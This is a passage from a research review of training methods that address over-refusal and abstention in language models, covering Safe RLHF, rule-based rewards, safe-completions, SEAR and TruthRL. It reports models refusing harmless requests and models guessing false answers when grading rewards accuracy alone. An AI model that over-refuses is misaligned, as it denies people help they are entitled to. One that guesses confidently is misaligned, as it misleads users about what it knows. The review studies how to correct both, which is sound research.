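In an earlier version of the method, Llama read the request again with each answer, and in 291 of the 481 pairs it described the same request differently for the two answers. Having Llama describe each request once, without seeing an answer, reversed 65 of the 465 labels and lowered refusals of benign prompts by a further 2.99 percentage points. The instructions to Llama also changed, so the single description may not fully explain these results.

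The AI judge, the same Llama model, gave its verdicts directly after reading a short description of the rules. It reversed 93 of 443 labels. Training on its labels left the refusal rate for benign prompts about where it started, 5.11 points higher than training on the rules' labels did. Refusals of toxic prompts showed no detectable difference. The pairs came from a set that Lyu and Rahmani had selected with the rules' help, so this isn't a general comparison of rules and judges. But both trained models learned from the same answers with the same loss, so the result is good evidence that the labels alone can affect over-refusal.

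None of these figures measures safety. The refusal detector looks for set phrases in the first 400 characters of each response. A model that doesn't refuse a toxic prompt may give dangerous instructions or a safe alternative, and one that starts with a refusal may go on to say something harmful. The drop from 86.11% to 84.98% could therefore be good or bad. The detector can also miss an over-refusal that doesn't use these phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of the wording of refusals in training data, counts a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for.

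The rules also depend on how accurately Llama describes the requests. Six people checked its descriptions of 200 prompts. For 43, Llama recorded a request for steps where most raters saw none, and it never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, a request for steps makes a refusal "justified" and a useful answer "harmful", so this error favours over-refusal. If Llama classified the locked-out user's question as privacy instead of a benign topic, the rules would favour the refusal. The trained model still refused two in five harmless prompts.

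### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

Raters who give a single overall preference must weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. When Dai and colleagues asked for separate rankings in Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The separate rankings also let the developers decide later how to combine the two.

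Training combines a helpfulness reward R with the cost model's score C, which is above zero for harmful answers. It aims for

the highest average R(answer), provided that average C(answer) + d ≤ 0,

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. The algorithm gives each answer a reward proportional to R − λ · C. It raises the weight λ while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it once the policy is safe enough.

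Changing λ matters because a harmless answer can lose to a refusal that is rated even less harmful. For example, instructions for recovering the user's own account might have R = 2 and C = −1, while a refusal has R = −1 and C = −3. Both count as safe because C is below zero. With λ = 2, R − λC is 4 for the instructions and 5 for the refusal, so training favours refusing a harmless request. With λ = 0.5, the instructions get 2.5 and the refusal gets 0.5, so training favours the instructions.

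Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as adjusting the weight during training. After three rounds of collecting data and training, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the model much more helpful. A model trained on the single overall preference became more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate. The gain in helpfulness makes widespread over-refusal unlikely, but the model could still refuse too often on particular topics.

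The limit also applies to the average cost across answers, so one harmful answer with a cost of 4 is allowed if four refusals have a cost of −1 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within even this limit.

### Scoring answers against written rules

Mu and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, called Rule-Based Rewards. During training, a language model grades each new answer on simple statements such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgmental". The total reward is

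r(answer) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, each φ is a number based on the grader's probabilities that such statements are true, and each w is a weight. The weights differ between requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. If, on a harmless request, the reward model gives a refusal a score of 2 and a useful answer 1.8, a weight of −3 on "refuses" lowers the refusal's score to −1.

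Comparisons still have a part in this. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of known quality for each prompt. For a harmful request, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the harmful content. They then chose the weights that put these answers in the right order, by minimizing

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

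over the pairs. This needed only 518 answers labelled by people, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

The table shows how people judged three large models that OpenAI trained. The second used the corrected comparisons, with refusals added as losing answers.

| Training | Responses with no unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
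| Human safety comparisons added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal that remained after the correction, but they also made the model somewhat less safe. On 790 unsafe requests from the chat collection WildChat, automatic grading found unsafe content in about 4% of responses from the model trained with rules, compared with 0.2% from the one trained with human comparisons. Some of the difference may come from how the rules classified requests, since people agreed with only 85% of the automatic decisions that a training prompt should be answered.

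Rules also need a capable grader. The largest grader judged about 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest about 44%, and over-refusal fell as the grader got larger.

OpenAI's next approach changed what the reward measures. Earlier training had rewarded its models for correctly deciding whether to refuse, which made the decision depend heavily on the apparent intent of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show OpenAI's o3 model fully answering a technical question about igniting fireworks, then refusing a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead:

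reward = helpfulness × safety.

One reward model scores safety against a written policy, and another scores helpfulness, which includes explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The next table applies the formula, with invented scores, to a question about how people break into email accounts.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
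| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Overview of common methods and defences | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal that offers help with account security | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

In the formula, safety can't exceed 1, so a refusal earns nothing extra for being more cautious than a safe answer. The formula also favours partial answers that users prefer to a refusal. In Safe RLHF, a refusal can earn extra for added caution as long as λ is above zero.

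To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human raters compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, ranging from harmless to malicious. They rated 90% of the new version's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

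In automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts, helpfulness rose slightly but significantly on harmless requests and by more than one point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious ones. The second gain is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives up to 3. The gain on harmless requests is more relevant to over-refusal, but it is an average rating and doesn't show how many requests were refused. In a separate test of 620 biology prompts, including harmless ones that looked dangerous, the new version was about half a point more helpful and equally safe.

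### Rewarding the reasoning separately

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that on safety questions this reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has already made. A model that never considers what a harmful reading of the request would involve may refuse anything that sounds suspicious. Kim and Kumar therefore trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, to explore harmful possibilities in its reasoning and then give a safe answer.

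On harmful prompts the training uses two rewards that pull in opposite directions. If M is the highest harm score that OpenAI's moderation tool gives a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

reasoning reward = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)

answer reward = 1 − M(answer).

With the cap of 0.3, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning more harmful than that. On harmless prompts, the model instead gets a helpfulness reward, which is the average of scores from a reward model and an AI judge. Without these prompts, the model could earn the full safety reward by always refusing.

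Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole text didn't work. The answers quickly became safe, but after that, training kept making the reasoning more harmful. Answers to harmless prompts also became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then left out samples whose answers were already as safe as possible, but this made the reasoning less harmful instead of more. Training became stable only when the reasoning and the answer each received their own reward.

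Their main measure combines how often the model behaved safely under attack with how often it answered harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B, separate rewards | 0.930 |
| Same starting model, combined reward for the whole text | 0.910 |
| Same starting model, reward for the answer only | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger safety-trained model | 0.909 |

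The first three models used the same data and reward models, and each was the average of four training runs, so the gain of 0.038 over ordinary answer rewards is reasonably well supported. But it is a poor measure of how much over-refusal fell. The combined score is the quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²) / 2), which gives models with uneven safety and compliance a slightly higher score than a plain average would. A model with perfect safety that refused 14% of harmless prompts would score 0.93, the same as a model with 93% on both measures.

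The training also produces harmful reasoning by design. Kim and Kumar judge safety by the final answer, which is reasonable only if users can't read the reasoning.

### Which gains require leaving comparisons behind?

Better pairs brought the largest single improvement. OpenAI's first reward model led to a policy that refused every harmless test request, and adding pairs in which a refusal loses reduced this to about 15%. In Lyu and Rahmani's experiment, better labels on fixed pairs brought smaller gains of 3 to 5 percentage points. Both changes kept the comparison format, so over-refusal on this scale does not come from a limit on what comparisons can express.

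The best evidence for going beyond comparisons comes from another OpenAI test, in which Mu and colleagues added the rule-based score to the reward model trained on the corrected human comparisons. In a medium-sized policy, this reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points compared with the reward model alone, probably because the rules penalize whatever refusal the policy produces during training, while a reward model has to generalize from the refusals in its data. Pairs with better coverage might have achieved some of the same reduction, but the test doesn't show how much.

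Safe-completions and SEAR provide much weaker evidence on this question, because their baselines didn't learn to refuse from comparisons either. OpenAI's refusal-trained model got a reward for correctly refusing, and SEAR's closest baseline got a safety score for its answer. These experiments show the value of changing what the score measures. A developer could use pairs to pursue the same goal as safe-completions, by including a safe overview among the candidates and ranking it above both a bare refusal and detailed instructions.

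Comparisons alone cannot set a limit on harm, so Safe RLHF also uses labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe. A single verdict on the whole text also cannot separate credit for the reasoning from credit for the answer, although raters could in principle compare the two parts separately.

Balanced pairs and written rules both require the developer to decide first which requests are harmless. If the developer classifies the locked-out user's question as a break-in request, the model will learn from the pairs to refuse it, and the rules will reward the refusal.

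## Can comparisons teach a model when to say "I don't know"?

Whether a refusal is right depends mostly on the request, which is part of the reward model's input. Abstentions are harder to judge because the reward model often can't check whether the answer the policy would otherwise give is true. A rater who looks up Aldermere's railway history may learn that "1871" is wrong, but the reward model receives only a plausible date.

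### A calculation with a careful rater

Suppose a policy can either answer a question or abstain, and its answers to questions of this kind are right with probability p. A rater checks every answer, prefers it to the abstention when it is right, and prefers the abstention when it is wrong. The reward model can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, so it gives all of them the same lead d over an abstention. The average Bradley–Terry loss is

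loss = −p · ln σ(d) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−d).

The loss is lowest when σ(d), the predicted share of wins for the answer, equals p, which gives

d = ln [p / (1 − p)].

The answer therefore scores higher than the abstention whenever p is above 0.5. If p is 0.6, d is 0.41, and a policy that starts out abstaining 10% of the time ends up abstaining 7% of the time with β = 1 and 0.2% of the time with β = 0.1.

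To judge whether that is a good result, give each outcome a value: 1 for a right answer, a for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. Answering is worth p − (1 − p) · c on average, which is more than a only if

p > (a + c) / (1 + c).

If a is 0 and c is 9, the policy should answer only when p exceeds 0.9. At p = 0.6, answering has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 and abstaining is worth 0, but the comparisons still favour answering.

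| Chance of being right | Lead of the answer in the fitted scores | Value of answering if c = 0 | If c = 1 | If c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.0 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The fitted lead has the same sign as the value of answering in every row only when c = 1, where an error loses as much as a right answer gains. The comparisons produce too much guessing when the penalty for errors is high, and too much abstaining when there is no penalty, even though a 30% chance of a point is then better than none.

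The rater made no mistakes in this example, and more raters would give the same result. Each label records only which response won, so the fitted score reflects how often answers win, not how much a user loses when one fails. Hedged wording is at a disadvantage for the same reason.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the outcome of a fact-check. With unlimited comparisons between random pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks each alternative by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. The paper also proves that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank alternatives by expected value.

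Their example is a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This hurts the students who needed the grant far more than it helps the majority.

Comparisons rank alternatives by expected value if the hidden context adds the same pattern of random variation to each. This condition holds in many ordinary cases, such as when raters are equally careless about every answer. It fails for abstention, because abstaining has a fixed value *a* whatever the fact-check finds, while an answer is worth 1 if it is right and −*c* if it is wrong.

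### Recording the strength of a preference

The most direct remedy is to ask raters how much better the preferred response is. With the values above, a right answer beats an abstention by 1 − a, and an abstention beats a wrong answer by a + c. A reward model that fits these numbers by regression learns their average:

p · (1 − a) − (1 − p) · (a + c) = [p − (1 − p) · c] − a.

This equals the expected gain from answering. In the example it is −3, so the abstention now gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on utilities recovers expected values in general, even when the reward model can't see the hidden context.

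Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tested this remedy by asking raters how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. They then fitted the difference between the two responses' scores to the stated amount. Five raters labelled more than 25,000 pairs this way, and reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time each judgment took.

A short proof supports the extra effort. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response on one of them. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method must pick the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on stated payments finds the most preferred model, given enough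 data and assuming an extra dollar is always worth the same.

They also criticize using choice frequencies to measure preference strength. Nearly everyone will prefer the better response whether it avoids an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. *ResponseRank* (2025) is more favourable to the standard method. It argues that RLHF often captures preference strength implicitly, since policies trained on arbitrary score differences would be unlikely to work as well as RLHF policies do.

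Both arguments have some merit. When raters judge by impression, they split over small differences and agree on large ones, so how often they prefer a response is a reasonable guide to how strongly they prefer it. But a rater who checks facts is certain whether the answer or the abstention is better, so how often each one wins depends only on how often the policy's answers are correct.

In their clearest experiment, Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred as a whole. The researchers then optimized a mixture of the two models, using either the raters' plain comparisons or their stated payments. DPO on the comparisons gave more weight to the preferred model in 83.29% of 401 trials, and the version that used payments did so in 90.27%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, payments led to the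 preferred model 92% of the time and comparisons 33%.

Training an ordinary chat model on the real data gave less dramatic results. Both versions produced the preferred response about half the time (51.6% with payments and 51.1% without). Weighted by the stated payments, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so payments shifted the training effort towards the cases that raters considered important. However, the version with payments did worse on matters of style (55.6% compared with 66.7%).

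None of these experiments tested abstention or involved real payments. The amount a rater says they would pay to get "I don't know" instead of a wrong date would also depend on whom the error harms. A wrong drug dose doesn't harm the rater, so a developer would have to ask what the correction is worth to the patient.

### Weighting the pairs

A developer who already knows what an error costs can keep the plain comparisons and change the loss. If every pair that an abstention wins counts w times, the best-fitting lead becomes

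d = ln [p / (w · (1 − p))],

and the answer outscores the abstention only if p > w / (1 + w). Setting w = (a + c) / (1 − a) reproduces the best threshold exactly. With a = 0 and c = 9, w is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. The same shift results from leaving the loss alone and adding ln 9, or about 2.2, to the score of every abstention.

So the comparisons in this example lack only one number, w, which differs from question to question because a wrong dose does far more harm than a wrong date for a village station. A developer could set w by topic, or derive it from the grades that raters already give. The weighted loss that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used for HelpSteer2 counts "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better". If raters chose "much better" when an abstention beat a wrong answer and "slightly better" when a right answer beat an abstention, the threshold would rise from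 0.5 to 0.75, an improvement but still well short of 0.9.

Heavy weights can have side effects, since counting a pair nine times is like including nine copies of it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an extreme example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and a policy with only one adjustable parameter. When the data contained equal numbers of each pair, DPO gave the best response the highest probability, 48%. When the pair without the best response appeared ten times as often as each of the others, DPO gave the best response the lowest probability, 21%. The effect should usually be milder in a language model, because its billions of parameters give it far more room to fit every pair. It is still worth measuring what else changes when abstention pairs are weighted heavily.

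### Comparing whole batches of answers

Raters can also show how bad they consider errors, without giving a number, by comparing two assistants' records over many questions instead of two single answers. Suppose one assistant gets six of ten questions right and four wrong, and another says "I don't know" to the same ten. If c = 9, the first scores 6 − 36 = −30 and the second scores 0, so the rater should choose the second.

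A few such choices are enough to locate the threshold. If the rater rejects the answering assistant when it gets 8 out of 10 answers right and accepts it at 19 out of 20, the threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.95. If an abstention is worth 0, an error is then between 4 and 19 times as bad as a correct answer is good. A policy that answers with a 60% chance of being right is a lottery, and decision theorists infer people's values from choices between lotteries in much the same way. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) designs such questions, each with two lotteries that have several possible outcomes.

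Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof doesn't apply to these choices, because it concerns comparisons between responses to a single prompt. Their experiment with three-prompt models suggests that people can judge small batches, but they estimate that a rater might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose models. Batches therefore take too much rater time to replace ordinary training pairs, though a developer could use a few hundred of them to set w.

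Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different safeguard for reward models that predict a distribution of scores, like those of Zhang and colleagues. They rank responses by a low point in the distribution. They trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested them on jailbreak prompts. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that ranked responses by the lowest 1% of its predicted scores did so 13.4% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower.

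The same caution might favour abstaining over a risky answer. But if an answer beats an abstention in 60% of comparisons, you can't tell from that alone which one's value varies. A steady value for the answer and a variable one for the abstention would fit the result equally well, and ranking by the low point would then favour the answer. The reward model would have to learn from other pairs that answers are the risky option.

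All of these remedies also leave the reward model unable to recognize which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.95 and the other half p = 0.25, for an average of 0.6. With w = 9, a reward model that can't separate the two groups will favour abstaining on everything, while one that can separate them will favour answering the first group, where each answer is worth 0.5 on average.

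### When raters don't check

Raters often lack the time or the sources to check facts. Suppose they notice only a share k of the wrong answers, and prefer an answer to an abstention unless they have found an error in it. An abstention then wins k · (1 − p) of its comparisons, and the fitted lead of the answer is

d = ln { [1 − k · (1 − p)] / [k · (1 − p)] }.

If raters catch half of the errors, an abstention can never win more than half of its comparisons, however unreliable the policy is. With k = 0.5 and p = 0.2, answers win 60% of the time even though four out of five are wrong. Weighting also becomes less effective, with a weight of 9 giving a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Stated payments have the same weakness, because raters won't offer money to remove an error they haven't noticed.

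Even noticing an error may not be enough. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, from September 2026, reports an experiment in which 599 people in the United States each read 18 general-knowledge questions with an AI system's responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to each question in advance. The third type of response was "I'm unable to answer that question", which the paper calls a refusal, though it is an abstention. Some participants also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

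The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Right answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Abstains on 2 of 18, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Abstains on 2 of 18, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Abstains on 4 of 18, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Abstains on 4 of 18, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

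Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions in every version, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the right ones (about 3.1 compared with 3.9 out of 5). Giving a reason for abstaining raised satisfaction when abstentions were infrequent. When they were frequent, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

If a developer used these ratings as rewards, the policy should answer every question, including those it is certain to get wrong. In general, a policy should abstain only when its probability of being right is below (A − W) / (R − W), where A, W and R are the values of an abstention, a wrong answer and a right answer. Even for infrequent abstentions with a reason, this threshold is (1.91 − 2.99) / (3.77 − 2.99), or about −1.4, and no probability can be below zero.

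This is a reason for caution about using satisfaction as a training signal, but it is only indirect evidence about comparisons. Participants rated responses one at a time, had no personal use for the answers, and were asked how satisfied they were, not which response was more honest or reliable. Raters with a reference answer and instructions to penalize invented facts could choose very differently.

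After the 18 responses, participants rated the system as a whole on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. These ratings did not differ significantly between versions. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.28. Only people with a strong need for definite answers rated it clearly higher, by 0.41 points. The heavy penalty for a single abstention mostly disappeared when people judged a longer record. This is encouraging for comparisons between batches.

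But the experiment didn't test well-chosen abstentions, because abstaining removed as many right answers as false ones. The version without abstentions gave nine right and nine false answers, the version with two gave eight of each, and the version with four gave seven of each. Participants did not rate the abstaining systems' remaining answers as more accurate, which the paper interprets as missing a signal of caution. The participants were correct, because half of the remaining answers were false in every version. A fairer test would compare a version that gives nine right and nine false answers with one that gives nine right answers, five false ones and four abstentions.

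### Legal questions with the evidence removed

The legal reward models of Franzone and colleagues, also from September 2026, avoid both the unchecked facts and the hidden context. Because the researchers had removed the relevant passages themselves, they knew when a response should abstain. The AI judge only had to identify whether a response attempted an answer, and four different judges agreed on this 99.9% of the time. The reward model also receives the passages as input, so it can in principle detect whether the relevant ones are missing. An attempted answer is likely to be right when they are present and unsupported when they are missing, so counting wins leads to a sensible choice across a wide range of penalties for errors.

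The 1,220 pairs contain losing abstentions as well as winning ones.

| Passages | Preferred response | Rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the answer | An attempted answer | An abstention | 610 |
| Lack the answer | An abstention | An attempted answer | 347 |
| Contain the answer | The better of two attempts | The worse attempt | 263 |

Most of the 347 pairs come from difficult cases. When the remaining passages were chosen at random, the four models that wrote the responses abstained 95% of the time, so at most 60 pairs had one attempt and one abstention. When a search method picked passages resembling the question, they abstained only about 74% of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore has to distinguish passages that answer the question from those that are only on a related subject.

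Training on the original pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy at choosing the better legal response only slightly, from 59.3% to 61.9%. Training on 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark with no legal focus, raised it to 67.6%, and using both sets gave 66.0%. Franzone and colleagues attribute the small gain from the original pairs to response length. The abstentions averaged about 11 tokens and the attempted answers paired with them about 100, so a model could learn to favour responses of a certain length instead of checking the passages.

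They had a language model rewrite the short responses to make the lengths more similar. Accuracy then rose to 81.8% with the legal pairs alone and 84.9% with both sets. They measured all of these figures on test pairs rewritten in the same way, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the rewriting.

For answerable questions, the rewriting also replaced abstentions that had lost to well-supported answers. The prompt told the model not to refuse and to give a confident answer that ignored the passages, and this invented answer became the losing response. As a result, an abstention hardly ever loses in the rewritten legal pairs. The same imbalance in OpenAI's early safety data led to over-refusal. High accuracy on the legal pairs therefore doesn't show that a reward model would penalize a needless "I don't know".

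The general benchmark still contained pairs in which a needless abstention loses. Its test set better shows how the model handled answerable questions after training on both sets.

| Model | Prefers answering when the passages suffice, before and after | Prefers abstaining when they don't, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 74.4% → 93.0% | 30.0% → 78.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 93.0% → 93.0% | 32.0% → 68.0% |
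| SFR-8B | 88.6% → 93.2% | 32.0% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8% → 93.2% | 20.0% → 60.0% |
| Phi4-mini | 81.8% → 90.9% | 30.0% → 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 90.5% → 92.9% | 32.0% → 42.0% |

Every model became better at preferring an abstention when the evidence was missing, and none became worse at preferring an answer when the evidence was present. Each percentage comes from only about 50 pairs, but the pattern is consistent. Comparisons can teach a reward model to value abstention selectively, at least when the data include pairs in which a needless abstention loses to an answer and the input shows whether the answer is available.

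The contrast between preferred and rejected responses seems to matter. Franzone and colleagues also trained Ministral-8B to imitate only the preferred responses in the same data. This raised its accuracy on the rewritten legal test set from 56.4% to 58.3%, while DPO raised it to 91.7%. However, the test favours DPO because it measures which of two responses the model assigns a higher probability, and DPO trains the difference between those probabilities.

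When the policy answers the Aldermere question from memory, no passage shows what information it lacks. To apply the same method, a developer would need to estimate how likely the policy is to be right, for example from how consistently it gives the same date when asked repeatedly, and include that estimate in the reward model's input. A developer who can check the answers during training and has decided how heavily to penalize errors could instead assign rewards directly to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

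## What do explicit rewards for abstention achieve?

If the developer knows when Aldermere's station opened, raters don't have to compare answers. A program can check the policy's answer against the right date and assign a reward. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now a standard way to train models on mathematics and factual questions. It also lets the developer set an abstention reward, a score for "I don't know" that is separate from the scores for right and wrong answers.

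### Why ordinary scoring favours a guess

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention earns the same as an error. If the policy has a 5% chance of guessing the right year, a guess earns 0.05 on average and an abstention earns 0. Guessing never earns less than abstaining, and it earns more on average whenever the policy has some chance of being right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests that developers use to compare finished models create the same incentive. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric may still place an abstention below an answer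 that counts as fair despite containing invented facts.

A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from 2025, in which each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

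Their proposal is to keep the existing tests and state the cost of an error in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target t, because an error costs t / (1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. A target of 0.5 implies a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

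A test can create the same incentive as a penalty for errors, without negative scores, by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −t / (1 − t). So giving 75% credit for an abstention creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for an error.

Stating the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, although with a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But some models do adjust. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the questions included an explanation of the scoring. The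 proposal is mainly meant to change what developers train their models to do, so the failures that Mohamadi and colleagues observed don't refute it.

### Three rewards and the updates they produce

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula for comparing an answer with an abstention, these rewards make answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 0.5.

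The training algorithm is GRPO, which gives each response in a group of answers to the same question an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantage of an abstention in three small groups.

| Responses in the group | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
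|---|---|---|
| One abstention, one wrong | 0 | +1.00 |
| One right, one abstention, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Two right, one abstention, one wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |

A reward with two values never favors abstention, but a reward with three values favors it whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in a sample of the policy's own answers. This applies the 0.5 threshold to that sample, so nobody has to label in advance which questions the policy can answer.

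Wei and colleagues trained models on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The next table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved documents.

| Training | Without documents: right / wrong / abstained | With documents: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% / 53% / 15% | 38% / 54% / 8% |
| Two-valued reward | 37% / 63% / 0% | 52% / 48% / 0% |
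| Three-valued reward | 31% / 21% / 49% | 44% / 19% / 37% |

Training with the two-valued reward produced the most right answers and eliminated abstention. With documents, the three-valued reward led to about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the two-valued reward. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time.

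Caution had a greater downside for the second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%, but right answers also fell, from 23% to 19%, and the model abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions.

An AI judge decided which answers were right. The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge, since the trained Llama model's rate of wrong answers on CRAG, with documents provided, was 18% to 20% under three different judges.

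### Moving the threshold

Several studies have varied the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and tried four rewards for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on medical entrance-exam questions with four possible answers plus "I don't know". The second column gives the threshold each reward implies.

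| Abstention reward | Answer if chance of being right exceeds | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The main pattern fits the thresholds well, although the test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model has no reason to abstain when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, and neither model did. Granite, which got 47% right before training, switched from answering almost everything to abstaining on most questions when the threshold moved from 0.375 to 0.5. Qwen started at 68% and changed more gradually. It also became more selective, since 82%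 of the answers it still gave at the highest setting were right.

Granite abstained on every question when the reward for abstaining was 0.3, but it would have scored higher by answering some of them. With a reward of 0, it had answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the 0.65 threshold. Answering the same questions at 0.3 would have earned it about 9 points per 100 questions in the full set, compared with 6 for abstaining on them.

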